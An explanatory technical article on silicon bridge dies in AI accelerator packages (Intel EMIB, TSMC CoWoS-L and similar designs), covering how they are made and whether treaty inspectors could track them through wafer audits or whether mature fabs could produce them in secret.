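# Embedded silicon bridges and the difficulty of tracking small bridge dies

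## What is a silicon bridge, and why does it matter for AI treaties?

A silicon bridge is a small, thin piece of silicon that carries dense wiring between two neighbouring chips inside one package. Makers of AI processors use bridges to connect a processor to its memory, and to join two processor chips so that they work as one. Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC both sell packages with bridges. A bridge replaces a much larger sheet of silicon, called an interposer, for reasons of cost and size. This matters for AI treaties because some proposals for international limits on AI depend on counting AI chips as factories produce them, and bridges may be much harder to count than interposers, which look fairly easy.

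### Dies, packages and memory

Chip factories, or fabs, build many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in modern plants. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The size of a die is limited because a lithography scanner (the machine that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer) can expose only a small field at a time. Engineers call the largest possible field, about 830 to 860 square millimetres, a reticle and use it as a unit of area.

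A bare die's contacts are too fine for a circuit board, so the die sits on a package substrate, an organic laminate with copper wiring that fans the contacts out to the board's coarser scale. Small balls of solder, called bumps, connect the die to the substrate. An AI accelerator is a package of several dies: one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Nvidia's B100, the example in Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, has two logic dies of about one reticle each, with eight HBM stacks along their edges.

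To make an HBM stack, the manufacturer piles as many as sixteen memory dies on a base die and connects them with vertical metal connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), that run through the pile. The stack supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The think tank CSIS points out in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that a processor with slow memory is idle much of the time, which no large data centre can afford when each accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars.

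The peak bandwidth of a memory link is a simple product, which Mahajan, Sankman and colleagues set out in *Embedded Multi‐die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB)*:

bandwidth = number of data lanes × data rate per lane

A designer can raise bandwidth by adding lanes or by running each lane faster. HBM uses many lanes and runs each fairly slowly, which allows simpler circuits and saves power. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count over 1,000 wires between the processor and one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's recent Blackwell accelerators. The standard for the next generation, HBM4, published by the industry body JEDEC in April 2025, specifies 2,048 data lines at up to 8 gigabits per second each, or up to about 2 terabytes per second per stack.

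An ordinary substrate has no room for so many wires. *HexaMesh* (2022) gives a typical bump spacing, or pitch, of 150 to 200 micrometres on a package substrate and 30 to 60 micrometres on silicon. Bump density is inversely proportional to the square of the pitch, so a square grid has about 44 bumps per square millimetre at 150 micrometres and about 1,100 at 30 micrometres.

A new memory standard, SPHBM4, is a partial exception to the need for fine wiring. It cuts the interface to 512 data lines and runs each several times faster, so the memory can sit on an ordinary organic substrate, but it needs a more complicated base die. According to Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, flagship accelerators will probably stay with HBM4 and its direct successors in the coming years. Accelerators that do so will still need the fine wiring.

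### From interposers to bridges

The older way to provide fine wiring is the silicon interposer, a sheet of silicon between the dies and the package substrate, with dense wires on its surface and TSVs running through it. A basic interposer contains only wiring, so a fab can make it on an older process than the dies above it. The first production device with an interposer was a reprogrammable chip from the American company Xilinx. It joined four dies from a 28-nanometre process on a 776-square-millimetre interposer from a 65-nanometre process, as *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) records. TSMC's interposer package, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), entered volume production in 2012, according to TSMC's *CoWoS* page. The variant with a full silicon interposer is now called CoWoS-S.

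An interposer must lie under everything it connects, so it has to grow with the package. According to TSMC's annual report for 2024, its largest silicon interposer grew from 1.0 reticle to 3.3 reticles in a decade. To make an interposer larger than one reticle, the fab has to stitch it, which means exposing neighbouring fields with different masks and lining up the wires at the seams.

In *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues explained why they wanted to stop doing this. They wrote that stitching with more than four masks slows production badly and makes errors at the seams hard to control. As interposers grow, each wafer also holds fewer of them, and defects spoil a larger share.

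Packages have kept growing. TSMC (2026) now produces CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and twenty HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware puts the area of the larger package at 12,020 square millimetres, "the size of a small plate". By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for fewer than six silicon sheets of that size.

Most of such a sheet could be made of a cheaper material with little loss. According to *HexaMesh*, fine wires on an interposer carry fast signals reliably only over about 2 millimetres or less. The dense wiring is therefore worth its cost in the narrow strips where two dies face each other across a gap. A bridge die supplies only that strip. It lies under the facing edges of the two dies, sized to fit them "like a door hinge", as Intel's *The Revolutions that Led to Chips Made Like Quilts* puts it. The two dies'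 bumps are close together directly over the bridge. Elsewhere they are farther apart, as Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* explains, and connect to the substrate in the usual way.

TSMC calls its bridges local silicon interconnects, or LSI. In its CoWoS-L package, they sit in a layer of moulding compound and copper wiring that serves as the interposer. Hu and colleagues built a test version with three logic dies and eight HBM stacks on a layer of 43 by 58 millimetres, about three reticles in area. The layer contained more than ten bridges, with wires as narrow as 0.8 micrometres. CoWoS-S would have needed a single piece of silicon of nearly 2,500 square millimetres to do the same job.

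Ravi Mahajan, the Intel engineer often credited with inventing the technique, describes the bridge itself as simple and easy to make by the standards of silicon chips. He told Intel that the hard part comes afterwards, when workers must thin the bridge to half the thickness of a sheet of paper and glue it precisely into position, and the assembly line must then bond it through about 8,000 solder joints without spoiling any.

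### A short history to 2024

Intel began working on the idea in the early 2000s, when its packaging engineers noticed that the number of signals a package could route was growing too slowly. By 2013 the company was confident enough to start a production programme, Mahajan recalls in a later interview with Intel. In August 2014 Intel announced the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge, or EMIB, to outside customers. It pitched EMIB as a cheaper design that replaced "an expensive silicon interposer" with a small bridge in the package and needed no TSVs. EMIB has been in high-volume manufacturing since 2017, at first mainly in reprogrammable chips. Intel has since added TSVs in a version named EMIB-T, because packages with HBM need power to come up through the bridge from below.

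TSMC followed in August 2020. *TSMC's Version of EMIB is 'LSI'* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported the announcement and gave much the same motive, that full interposers "are expensive and require quite a large silicon footprint". CoWoS-L was then still in pre-qualification. Hu and colleagues presented their test package at a conference in 2023, and the first commercial CoWoS-L, at 3.5 reticles, went into volume production in 2024. TSMC now recommends CoWoS-L, or a variant with an organic interposer, to any customer who needs more than 3.3 reticles.

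Nvidia made this matter for AI. Its A100 and H100 accelerators used CoWoS-S, but it chose CoWoS-L for the Blackwell generation to connect two large logic dies that exchange 10 terabytes per second. "As we move into Blackwell, we will use largely CoWoS-L," said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as quoted from Reuters in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. He added that Nvidia would also convert its existing CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. TechInsights' teardown of a B200, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), found bridges where earlier Nvidia accelerators had a single sheet of silicon.

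### Counting chips at the factory

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised accelerators, which gives an agreement on AI something physical to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that caps the computation in any one training run. To enforce the cap, member states would find the accelerators that already exist, track new ones as they leave production, and check what their owners do with them.

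Inspectors would track chip production, rather than just look for data centres, mainly because small data centres are hard to find. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. A violator might not need a large facility, because advances in distributed training will let many sites act as one, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, who prefer tracking chips. If every new accelerator is recorded at the factory, inspectors have to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins.

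The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. Three companies make HBM, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates packaging. The online notes to the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggest starting with HBM production and logic fabrication, then following later steps such as packaging. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to keep the chain concentrated so that fewer facilities need monitoring. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include some tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include caps on output.

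Much of this borrows from nuclear arms control. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed counting the world's most advanced AI chips at the production line, with continuous video of key machines, much as inspectors oversee the production of nuclear fuel. Each wafer, and later each die, would have a chain of custody, and the last holder would have to answer for any that went missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a corresponding duty for states to declare their AI chips and the machines that make them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites inspectors' counts of warheads on deployed missiles as a precedent for on-site inspections under AI agreements.

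A wafer-start audit would apply the same bookkeeping to a fab. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production, and is a common unit for measuring a fab's output. Inspectors would compare the number of blank wafers a fab received with the number it started on each process and the number it finished or scrapped. Multiplying the number of finished wafers by the number of dies that fit on each gives the maximum number of dies the fab can have made. If the fab declared far fewer good dies than that, it would have to explain the difference. Market analysts already attempt a rougher version from outside. Patel and colleagues, for instance, model HBM wafer starts for each supplier.

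Interposer wafers look like good candidates for such an audit. An accelerator of the H100's generation needs an interposer whatever the design of its logic die, and each interposer covers about 2,500 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has area for at most 28 of them, and fewer fit in practice because rectangles leave gaps at the wafer's round edge. A secret programme to build a million such accelerators in a year would therefore need at least 36,000 interposer wafers, or about 3,000 a month, before any losses, and a fab's records ought to show production on that scale.

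A count of interposers would never have given the exact number of accelerators. TSMC's customers have also put network chips and supercomputer processors on interposers, so the total only gives an upper limit. TSMC's organic variant, CoWoS-R, has no silicon interposer to count, though its wiring is coarser. These gaps are tolerable as long as the leading accelerators all depend on large silicon interposers.

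Blackwell's CoWoS-L packages use small silicon bridges instead of a full silicon interposer, so an auditor who watched only interposer wafers would miss them. The auditor could count wafers of bridge dies instead, but the dies are small and many more fit on each wafer, which leaves fewer wafers to find. How much this weakens a treaty depends on whether a state could make the bridge dies in secret, and on how many packages would be ruined and how much extra assembly work would be needed.

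## How are bridges built into a package?

A bridge has to lie beneath the facing edges of two dies, and the surface above it has to be flat enough for thousands of solder joints to form. Manufacturers put bridges in one of two places. Intel's EMIB embeds them in the package substrate, the organic board that an accelerator needs anyway, so the package has no interposer. TSMC's CoWoS-L embeds them in a separate layer of moulding compound, called the reconstituted interposer, which replaces the silicon interposer. That layer is still processed as a wafer containing the interposers for many packages, which are later sawn apart.

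An inspector could in principle count the interposer wafers on a CoWoS-L line, even though they contain much less silicon than before. An EMIB line has only substrates and a supply of small bridge dies. Intel (2026) advertises it as a benefit that the chips communicate "without a large wafer-based interposer".

### EMIB: bridges in the substrate

An EMIB package begins on two production lines, one for silicon and one for substrates. *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package*, by Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues, describes both in its account of a reprogrammable radio chip that Intel developed under a US Department of Defense programme.

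A fab makes wafers of bridges using only the back end of its process, the steps that add metal wiring. It skips the earlier steps, which make transistors, because a plain bridge has none. Poonjolai and colleagues show an example with four metal layers. The second and fourth carry signals, and the first and third are grounds. A wire and the gap beside it together take up 4 micrometres, so each signal layer fits 250 wires into a millimetre of die edge.

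Manufacturers then thin the wafer to less than 75 micrometres, as evenly as they can, because the finished bridge must fit within the top two layers of the substrate. They then cut the wafer into bridge dies. According to the trade magazine Chip Scale Review (2022), EMIB bridges range from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 millimetres, and most are smaller than 5 by 5 millimetres.

Meanwhile, a substrate maker builds the organic board in layers. It laminates a resin film onto the board, drills holes through the film, and plates copper into the holes and across the surface as wiring. It repeats these steps for each layer. For an EMIB substrate, when the maker reaches the final build-up layer, it makes a cavity for each bridge.

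*Lithographic cavity formation to enable EMIB bump pitch scaling*, an Intel patent (Darmawikarta, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022), explains why the cavity is difficult to cut. A laser removes the resin with a series of overlapping shots. The machine re-aims the beam for each shot, adding a small error each time, so the cavity wall comes out slightly wavy. Depth is also hard to control. The thickness of a multi-layer organic substrate can vary by more than 40 micrometres, so the laser may burn too deep and damage the copper pads below.

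The patent proposes a way to make the bridge's cavity without a laser. While plating the ordinary wiring, the maker would also plate a solid block of copper where the bridge will go, then later etch it away. The same mask would define the block and the surrounding wiring, so the cavity would be within about 3 micrometres of its intended size and position. A patent is only evidence of what a company has considered, and Intel's suppliers may well still use lasers.

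Next, a machine places the bridge in the cavity, where adhesive holds it. In plain EMIB, the bridge needs only this adhesive underneath because all its electrical contacts are on top. The substrate maker then uses heat and pressure to laminate another resin layer over the whole board. The resin covers the bridge and flows into the gap around it, which Darmawikarta and colleagues put at 100 micrometres or less. This layer has to leave the board flat enough for the dies.

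The bridge's contacts are now under resin. To reach them, the maker opens small holes, or vias, and fills them with copper. The vias above the bridge are finer and closer together than those elsewhere. Each one has to land on a particular contact, so a bridge that has shifted in its cavity can spoil the connection.

The substrate is then ready for the logic dies and memory. Each die that sits over a bridge has tiny copper-pillar bumps with solder caps over the bridge and larger solder bumps everywhere else. Poonjolai and colleagues give a pitch of 55 micrometres for the bumps over the bridge. The bridge has no bumps, so the factory that prepares the dies has to form both kinds of bump on one wafer and control their heights closely. If some bumps are too short, they will not reach the substrate.

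Manufacturers attach the dies by thermocompression bonding, in which a heated tool presses each die into place while the solder melts. A liquid resin called underfill then seeps into the narrow space beneath the die, where it hardens and protects the joints. The underfill has to flow between both tightly packed and widely spaced bumps without trapping air.

After the bridges are in the substrate, assembly is fairly ordinary. Intel describes making the substrate as the only departure from standard packaging. Poonjolai and colleagues count one step fewer than in assembly with a silicon interposer, because with EMIB manufacturers attach the dies directly to the substrate instead of attaching them to an interposer and then attaching the interposer to the substrate. But EMIB moves some of the difficulty to the substrate factory, which must control resin thickness and the evenness of copper plating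 more tightly.

One substrate can hold many bridges. Poonjolai and colleagues tested a package with eight bridges connecting a large compute die to two smaller dies, two transceivers and two HBM stacks. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor has ten bridges between its main dies and four more in the version with HBM, according to James, an analyst at TechInsights.

IBM has demonstrated a simpler way to use a substrate cavity. It puts the fine bumps on the bridge and bonds the bridge directly to the dies. According to Chip Scale Review, the substrate maker then doesn't have to bury the bridge or laminate a layer over it. The substrate is a regular one with an open cavity on top.

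### EMIB-T: power through the bridge

A die over a bridge gets its power from the substrate below, but the bridge blocks the direct path, so current has to come up beside the bridge and then travel sideways to reach the bumps above it. Intel left through-silicon vias (TSVs) out of the original bridge to keep it simple and cheap, according to Tom's Hardware. The sideways route was acceptable for products such as Sapphire Rapids, but accelerators with HBM4 need more current than it can supply.

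Two formulas explain why the detour gets worse as current rises:

voltage drop = current × resistance

power lost as heat = current² × resistance

AI processors run at low voltages, so a package that consumes several kilowatts draws thousands of amperes. In *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era*, an Intel white paper, Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen (2026) compare two processors powered by a regulator on the circuit board. The 1-kilowatt processor loses 89 watts to resistance along the way, and the 5-kilowatt processor loses 2,222 watts, because five times the current causes about 25 times the loss. These figures cover the whole path from the regulator, of which the detour that current takes around a bridge is one part. According to the paper, the detour also crowds current into the bumps near the edge of the bridge, making those joints less reliable.

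EMIB-T removes the detour by running TSVs up through the bridge, but this makes the bridge considerably more complicated. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, report that a cross-section Intel showed has ten metal layers, compared with four in the older bridge that Poonjolai and colleagues describe. Only four of the ten layers route signals. The stack also includes a power mesh, a metal grid that distributes current across the bridge.

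Capacitors sit between the first and second metal layers, each with a thin insulator between two metal plates. They store a little charge close to the circuits. When the circuits suddenly draw more current, the capacitors supply some of it before the regulator can respond, which keeps the voltage steadier. Intel had already put this type of capacitor in EMIB-M, a version without TSVs.

In a conference paper on connecting HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4, Intel reports that TSVs in the bridge cut the steady voltage drop by 68 to 80 percent compared with conventional EMIB. A reduction of that size is plausible because a vertical path through a thin bridge is far shorter than a path around it. The paper also reports that the capacitors improve the power network's response to rapidly changing current, measured by its impedance, by more than 82 percent compared with an EMIB-T package without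 them.

In the same paper, Intel's engineers simulated the memory link itself. Power connections take up space that signals could use, so they put the longest signal wires on the least congested layers. At 12 gigabits per second on each line, the receiver could read each bit correctly during about two-thirds of its duration, without any circuitry to clean up the signal. In this simulation, at least, the bridge could carry both power and fast memory signals.

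A bridge with TSVs needs an electrical connection to the substrate beneath it, so glue alone is not enough. *Embedded bridge with through-silicon vias* (Vaidya, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), another Intel patent, describes one way to do this. The copper vias initially extend only partway through the silicon. The manufacturer attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and etches silicon from the exposed side until the tips of the vias stick out. It then covers that side with insulator, polishes it until the copper shows, and plates a pad onto each tip.

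The substrate maker makes the cavity deep enough to expose copper pads on its floor. A machine then places the bridge on these pads and attaches it with solder or an adhesive film that contains conductive particles. The remaining steps resemble those of plain EMIB. The maker laminates resin over the bridge, drills through it with a laser that stops at the metal of the bridge's pads, fills the holes with copper, and adds bumps.

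Intel may use a different process in production, though other sources suggest that it solders the bridges. *Accelerating Next-Generation EMIB-T Packaging* (Bhattacharya, 2026), from the design-software company Synopsys, mentions bumps on the back of EMIB-T bridges. An Intel patent application, *Microelectronic Package with Substrate Cavity for Bridge-Attach* (Karhade, Alur and colleagues, 2021), describes solder bumps inside the cavity. With either process, an EMIB-T bridge has electrical joints on both faces, so it has to line up with the wiring below as well as the dies above.

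Intel also wants finer connections and larger packages. One EMIB-T test package has two reticles' worth of silicon, with bumps at pitches of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres. Another joins two reticle-sized dies with a single bridge of 3 by 18 millimetres, at a pitch of 25 micrometres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs*, EMIB-T can support a package of 120 by 180 millimetres with more than 38 bridges.

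Designing so many bridges by hand would be slow. Bhattacharya says that Synopsys and Intel developed software that reads a map of the dies' bumps and calculates the size and position of every bridge. Intel promotes the ability to customise the bridge for each connection, so one accelerator might contain several bridge designs.

### CoWoS-L: bridges in a moulded interposer

TSMC's process also begins with the bridge dies, and Hu and colleagues describe two kinds, LSI-1 and LSI-2. For both, the fab first makes TSVs in a 300-millimetre wafer and adds a layer of copper wiring. It then builds the rest of the wiring in glass for LSI-1 and in a polymer for LSI-2, which has coarser wires. Finally, it forms copper vias on top of each die to connect it to the interposer's wiring.

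LSI dies can also contain deep trench capacitors. These do the same job as the capacitors in EMIB-T, but they extend into narrow trenches in the silicon, so they store more charge in the same area. Hu and colleagues measured about 1,100 nanofarads per square millimetre, roughly twice the 500 that Intel discloses for EMIB-T. TSMC limits these capacitors to about 300 square millimetres on any one piece of silicon, because a larger area would too often contain a defect. Splitting the silicon into several bridges lets a package have a larger total area of capacitors.

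TSMC tests the LSI dies first and uses only the known-good ones. It then builds the interposer around them on a carrier wafer, starting with upright copper posts. These posts, which TSMC calls through-insulator vias, provide a direct vertical path between the substrate and the dies in the finished interposer. TSMC next places the LSI dies among the posts, fills the gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface flat. It doesn't need to cut a cavity for the LSI dies, because the compound fills the space around them.

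The factory adds a layer of copper wiring, called a redistribution layer, to the flat surface. This layer connects the posts and the LSI dies to the spots where the upper dies' bumps will land. The factory then attaches the logic dies and HBM stacks, fills the space under them with underfill, and encloses them in more moulding compound. TSMC calls this order "chip last" because the expensive dies go on only after the bridges and the front wiring are in place. If a fault shows up before then, the factory loses the bridges and the moulding work but no logic dies or memory.

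To connect the interposer to the substrate, workers add a second redistribution layer to the back of the interposer, followed by larger solder bumps. As in other versions of CoWoS, a saw then cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own piece of interposer and set of dies. Workers mount each module on an organic package substrate and finish the package with a ring around the dies or a lid over them.

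In the finished package, signals between neighbouring dies go down into an LSI die, across its fine wiring and up again. Power and outside signals can pass straight through the copper posts, which weaken fast signals less than TSVs do. The LSI dies also have TSVs, so power can come up directly beneath the edges where neighbouring dies meet. TSMC's bridge had this vertical path from the start, while Intel added it later in EMIB-T.

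Hu and colleagues used this process for their 2023 test package, which had a substrate of 70 by 76 millimetres and more than ten bridges. The layout requires about that many, because eight memory stacks need at least eight links to the logic dies, and joining the three logic dies takes at least two more.

To see whether the structure would last, the team wired up chains of connections, including one with hundreds of TSVs and one with more than 50 copper posts. They cycled some packages 1,500 times between −40 and 125 degrees Celsius and exposed others to humidity and prolonged heat. The chains' resistance did not change significantly. The moulding compound seems to have helped by acting as a buffer between the silicon dies and the substrate, which expand by different amounts as they warm.

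This interposer's area matters to a treaty inspector because it limits how many fit on a wafer. At about 2,500 square millimetres, it is as large as the largest silicon interposer TSMC had then qualified, so a wafer holds no more of them than of the silicon ones. TSMC replaces most of the silicon with moulding compound but still has to put about as many wafers through its packaging line as before.

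The LSI dies are less informative about what a factory is making. TSMC says that customers can use the same LSI design in several products, and that an LSI die can connect a logic die to either another logic die or memory. A wafer of LSI dies therefore may not be tied to a particular accelerator.

### Other moulded bridges

Two Taiwanese packaging contractors, ASE and SPIL, make packages with much the same structure as CoWoS-L. The industry calls these "fan-out" packages because the moulding compound around the silicon lets the wiring spread beyond the silicon's edges. Chip Scale Review (2023) finds SPIL's version very similar to CoWoS-L.

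*Warpage Evaluation in Embedded Bridge Package for Advanced Package Solutions* (Wudjud, Lo and colleagues, 2025) shows the steps of FOCoS-Bridge, ASE's process. ASE forms tall copper pillars and mounts the bridge dies on a carrier, then adds moulding compound and wiring. It attaches the processor and HBM, applies underfill and moulds everything a second time. After removing the carrier, it adds solder bumps, cuts the modules apart and mounts them on substrates. Wudjud and colleagues studied a design with two bridges, of 3 by 12 and 3 by 10 millimetres, in a module of 865 square millimetres. This module is much smaller than TSMC's test package, but the steps follow almost the same order.

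SPIL calls its basic version a fan-out embedded bridge, or FO-EB, and adds a T when the bridge has TSVs. *Fan-Out Embedded Bridge with TSV*, by SPIL engineers Lin, Ho and Wang, compares solder and copper for connecting the underside of such a bridge. In the copper trials the bridges shifted slightly, so some contacts only partly overlapped and might crack. Lin and colleagues judged solder easier to control and less risky.

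SPIL also embedded small components in the moulding compound to steady the voltage, and reports up to 40 percent less electrical noise. Components in the lower layer, beside the bridges, helped more than those in the upper layer because they were closer to the processor. The test module resembled a real accelerator, with one logic die and eight HBM stacks, and passed its reliability tests without cracks or separation between layers.

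AMD used a bridge of this kind in its MI200 accelerators, which power the Frontier supercomputer. Swaminathan (2022), in *The next frontier*, explains that AMD wanted to avoid carving a cavity into the substrate. Its elevated fanout bridge sits above the substrate, among copper pillars that connect the dies to the board. The bridge is thin enough that the pillars hardly raise the dies. The factory can define the whole module by lithography, which Swaminathan says places the bridge more accurately than embedding it in a substrate. An MI200 module can have two compute dies and eight HBM stacks.

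The bridge in AMD's design is part of a separate layer between the dies and the substrate, although AMD contrasts the design with a silicon interposer. James thought the design closely resembled SPIL's fan-out embedded bridge. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures*, an AMD presentation (Dhavaleswarapu, 2024), describes it as a combination of redistribution wiring and a silicon bridge. AMD went back to a silicon interposer for its next accelerator, the MI300.

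### The variants compared

Among these designs, only Intel's do without a wafer-format interposer.

| Variant | Where the bridge sits | TSVs in the bridge? | Wafer-format interposer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S (TSMC) | No bridge | No bridge; the interposer has TSVs | Yes, silicon |
| EMIB (Intel) | Cavity in the package substrate | No | No |
| EMIB-T (Intel) | Cavity in the package substrate | Yes | No |
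| CoWoS-L (TSMC) | Moulded layer between dies and substrate | Yes | Yes, moulded |
| FOCoS-Bridge (ASE) | Moulded layer between dies and substrate | Not specified | Yes, moulded |
| FO-EB (SPIL) | Moulded layer between dies and substrate | No | Yes, moulded |
| FO-EB-T (SPIL) | Moulded layer between dies and substrate | Yes | Yes, moulded |
| Elevated fanout bridge (AMD) | Among copper pillars above the substrate | Not specified | Probably, if the process resembles SPIL's |

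## Can almost any mature fab make bridge dies?

Most mature fabs, the chip factories that run processes of 28 nanometres and above, could make the simplest bridge dies, which have only a few layers of wide copper wires. The bridges in the newest accelerator packages are harder to make because they also contain through-silicon vias (TSVs) and dense capacitors, and a fab that makes ordinary mature chips may not have the equipment for either. The difference matters for a treaty because there are many mature fabs, while the proposals for counting chips focus on the few plants that make HBM and advanced logic.

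### Three grades of bridge

A passive bridge has no transistors, and the simplest kind is only wiring. More capable passive bridges add TSVs and capacitors, though EMIB-M adds only capacitors. An active bridge also has transistors, so it can, for example, regulate voltage or strengthen a signal as it crosses.

| Grade | Examples | What the fab must add to plain copper wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, without TSVs | EMIB, FO-EB | Nothing, apart from thinning the wafer |
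| Passive, with TSVs and capacitors | EMIB-T, LSI | Deep etching, copper filling, and trenches or thin films for the capacitors |
| Active | TSMC's active LSI; planned for EMIB | Transistors, usually with TSVs to power them |

Active bridges are only now arriving. TSMC presented an active LSI at a circuit-design conference in 2026, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), and Intel has active bridges and built-in voltage regulators on its roadmap. A mature fab could make some of these, since it already makes transistors. A voltage regulator can use fairly old transistors, but a circuit that strengthens signals at 10 gigabits per second or more would be much easier to build at 28 nanometres than at 180. A secret programme could do without active bridges, because today's accelerators work with passive ones.

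### How fine is the wiring?

The wires in a bridge are very wide by chipmaking standards. Hu and colleagues give a minimum width of 0.8 micrometres for the wires and the gaps between them in LSI-1, the finer of TSMC's two kinds of LSI die, and 2 micrometres in LSI-2. EMIB's published dimensions are close to those of LSI-2. SemiWiki's account of an interview with Intel's Ravi Mahajan describes wires 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres thick, spaced 2 micrometres apart, with 2 micrometres of insulation between layers.

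A process name such as "28 nanometres" labels a generation of technology, and the wires are wider than the number in the name. The table compares the wiring in bridges with the finest wiring that typical mature processes can print.

| Wiring | One wire plus one gap, in micrometres | Light that the fab uses or could use |
|---|---|---|
| 28-nanometre process | About 0.1 | 193 nanometres, with water between lens and wafer |
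| 65-nanometre process | About 0.2 | 193 nanometres |
| 180-nanometre process | About 0.5 | 248 nanometres |
| LSI-1 | 1.6 | 365 nanometres is enough |
| LSI-2 and EMIB | 4 | 365 nanometres is enough |

Even a 180-nanometre process, which dates from the late 1990s, prints wiring about three times finer than LSI-1 and eight times finer than EMIB. A standard formula gives the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print:

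narrowest line = k₁ × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture of the lens

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The factor k₁ gets smaller as the fab runs the machine closer to its limit. A value of about 0.6 is comfortable, and 0.25 is the physical limit for a single exposure. An old machine with 365-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.6 comfortably prints lines of about 0.37 micrometres, less than half the width of an LSI-1 wire. Fabs bought many such machines in the 1990s, and manufacturers still sell new ones. Some lithography machines for packaging plants have an aperture of only about 0.16 and print lines of about 1.4 micrometres, which is still fine enough for EMIB and LSI-2.

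Finer wires would in fact make a worse bridge, because thin wires resist current:

resistance = resistivity × length ÷ (width × thickness)

A bridge maker needs thick copper, which many mature fabs already offer as a top layer for power and radio chips. Hu and colleagues report that LSI-1's wires are 2 micrometres thick. At copper's normal resistivity, a 2-millimetre length of this wire has a resistance of about 21 ohms, and the same length of EMIB wire has less than 9. The finest wire from a 65-nanometre process, roughly 0.1 micrometres wide and 0.2 thick, would have about 1,700 ohms over the same length. SemiWiki reproduces an electrical model of EMIB with a 50-ohm output circuit, so a 1,700-ohm wire would slow the signal drastically.

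Bridges also avoid the stitching that large interposers need. Even Intel's 18-millimetre test bridge fits into a single exposure, with room for many copies.

The oldest fabs are at a disadvantage because most 180-nanometre lines use aluminium wiring and many run 200-millimetre wafers, while TSMC makes its LSI dies with copper on 300-millimetre wafers. Copper became common with the next generation, at about 130 nanometres. A fab with only aluminium could probably make a coarse bridge, but it would need copper plating and polishing equipment to copy EMIB or LSI-1.

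LSI-2 uses a simpler kind of wiring than LSI-1 above the first metal layer. For LSI-1, the fab cuts trenches in glass, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. For LSI-2, it plates copper through a patterned mask and insulates the wires with a polymer, much as packaging contractors make redistribution layers. The fine wiring of an LSI-2 die could therefore be made outside a conventional fab, although this reasoning doesn't cover the TSVs beneath it.

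### Finishing a plain bridge

Every grade of bridge must be thin. A blank 300-millimetre wafer is about 775 micrometres thick and an EMIB bridge is less than 75, so making one means grinding away more than 90 percent of the silicon. Mature fabs often leave this to outside contractors. Packaging companies and memory makers thin wafers routinely, and HBM depends on it. Thick copper on one side can make a thinned wafer curl, but a plain bridge has only four metal layers, and makers can support the wafer on a temporary carrier.

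Bridge dies can be harder to test than to print. A plain bridge has no circuits to test itself, so a tester has to touch both ends of a wire to check it. These ends are contacts in dense grids, spaced 55 micrometres apart in older EMIB bridges and 45 micrometres apart in Intel's Granite Rapids server processor. Many mature chips have fewer contacts, often arranged along the edges, so their makers may not own probes for such dense grids.

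A fab could work around this by adding larger test pads, testing many wires linked in a chain, or testing only a sample of dies and inspecting the rest with cameras. A manufacturer that skipped the test could still make bridges, but would risk attaching expensive logic and memory to a defective one.

Designing a bridge also takes specialist knowledge. Mahajan told SemiWiki that Intel would design EMIB bridges for its customers as a service, because the spacing of the wires, the pattern of grounded wires between them and the strength of the output circuits all affect one another. A supplier that makes bridges for Intel can receive a finished design. A state working in secret would need its own engineers or a stolen design, though any team able to design the accelerator itself could easily design four layers of passive wiring.

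### TSVs, capacitors and ten layers of metal

A fab that adds TSVs has to make much deeper holes than ordinary chips have. The contact holes in a logic chip are usually less than a micrometre deep, while the TSVs in a typical interposer are about 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep. To make them, the fab uses a plasma that alternately etches the silicon and coats the sides of the hole, which keeps the hole from widening as it deepens. The fab then lines the hole with insulating glass and a thin metal film and plates copper from the bottom up, because copper that closed the top too soon would leave an empty pocket inside. Copper swells when heated, so the fab heats the wafer before polishing the surface flat.

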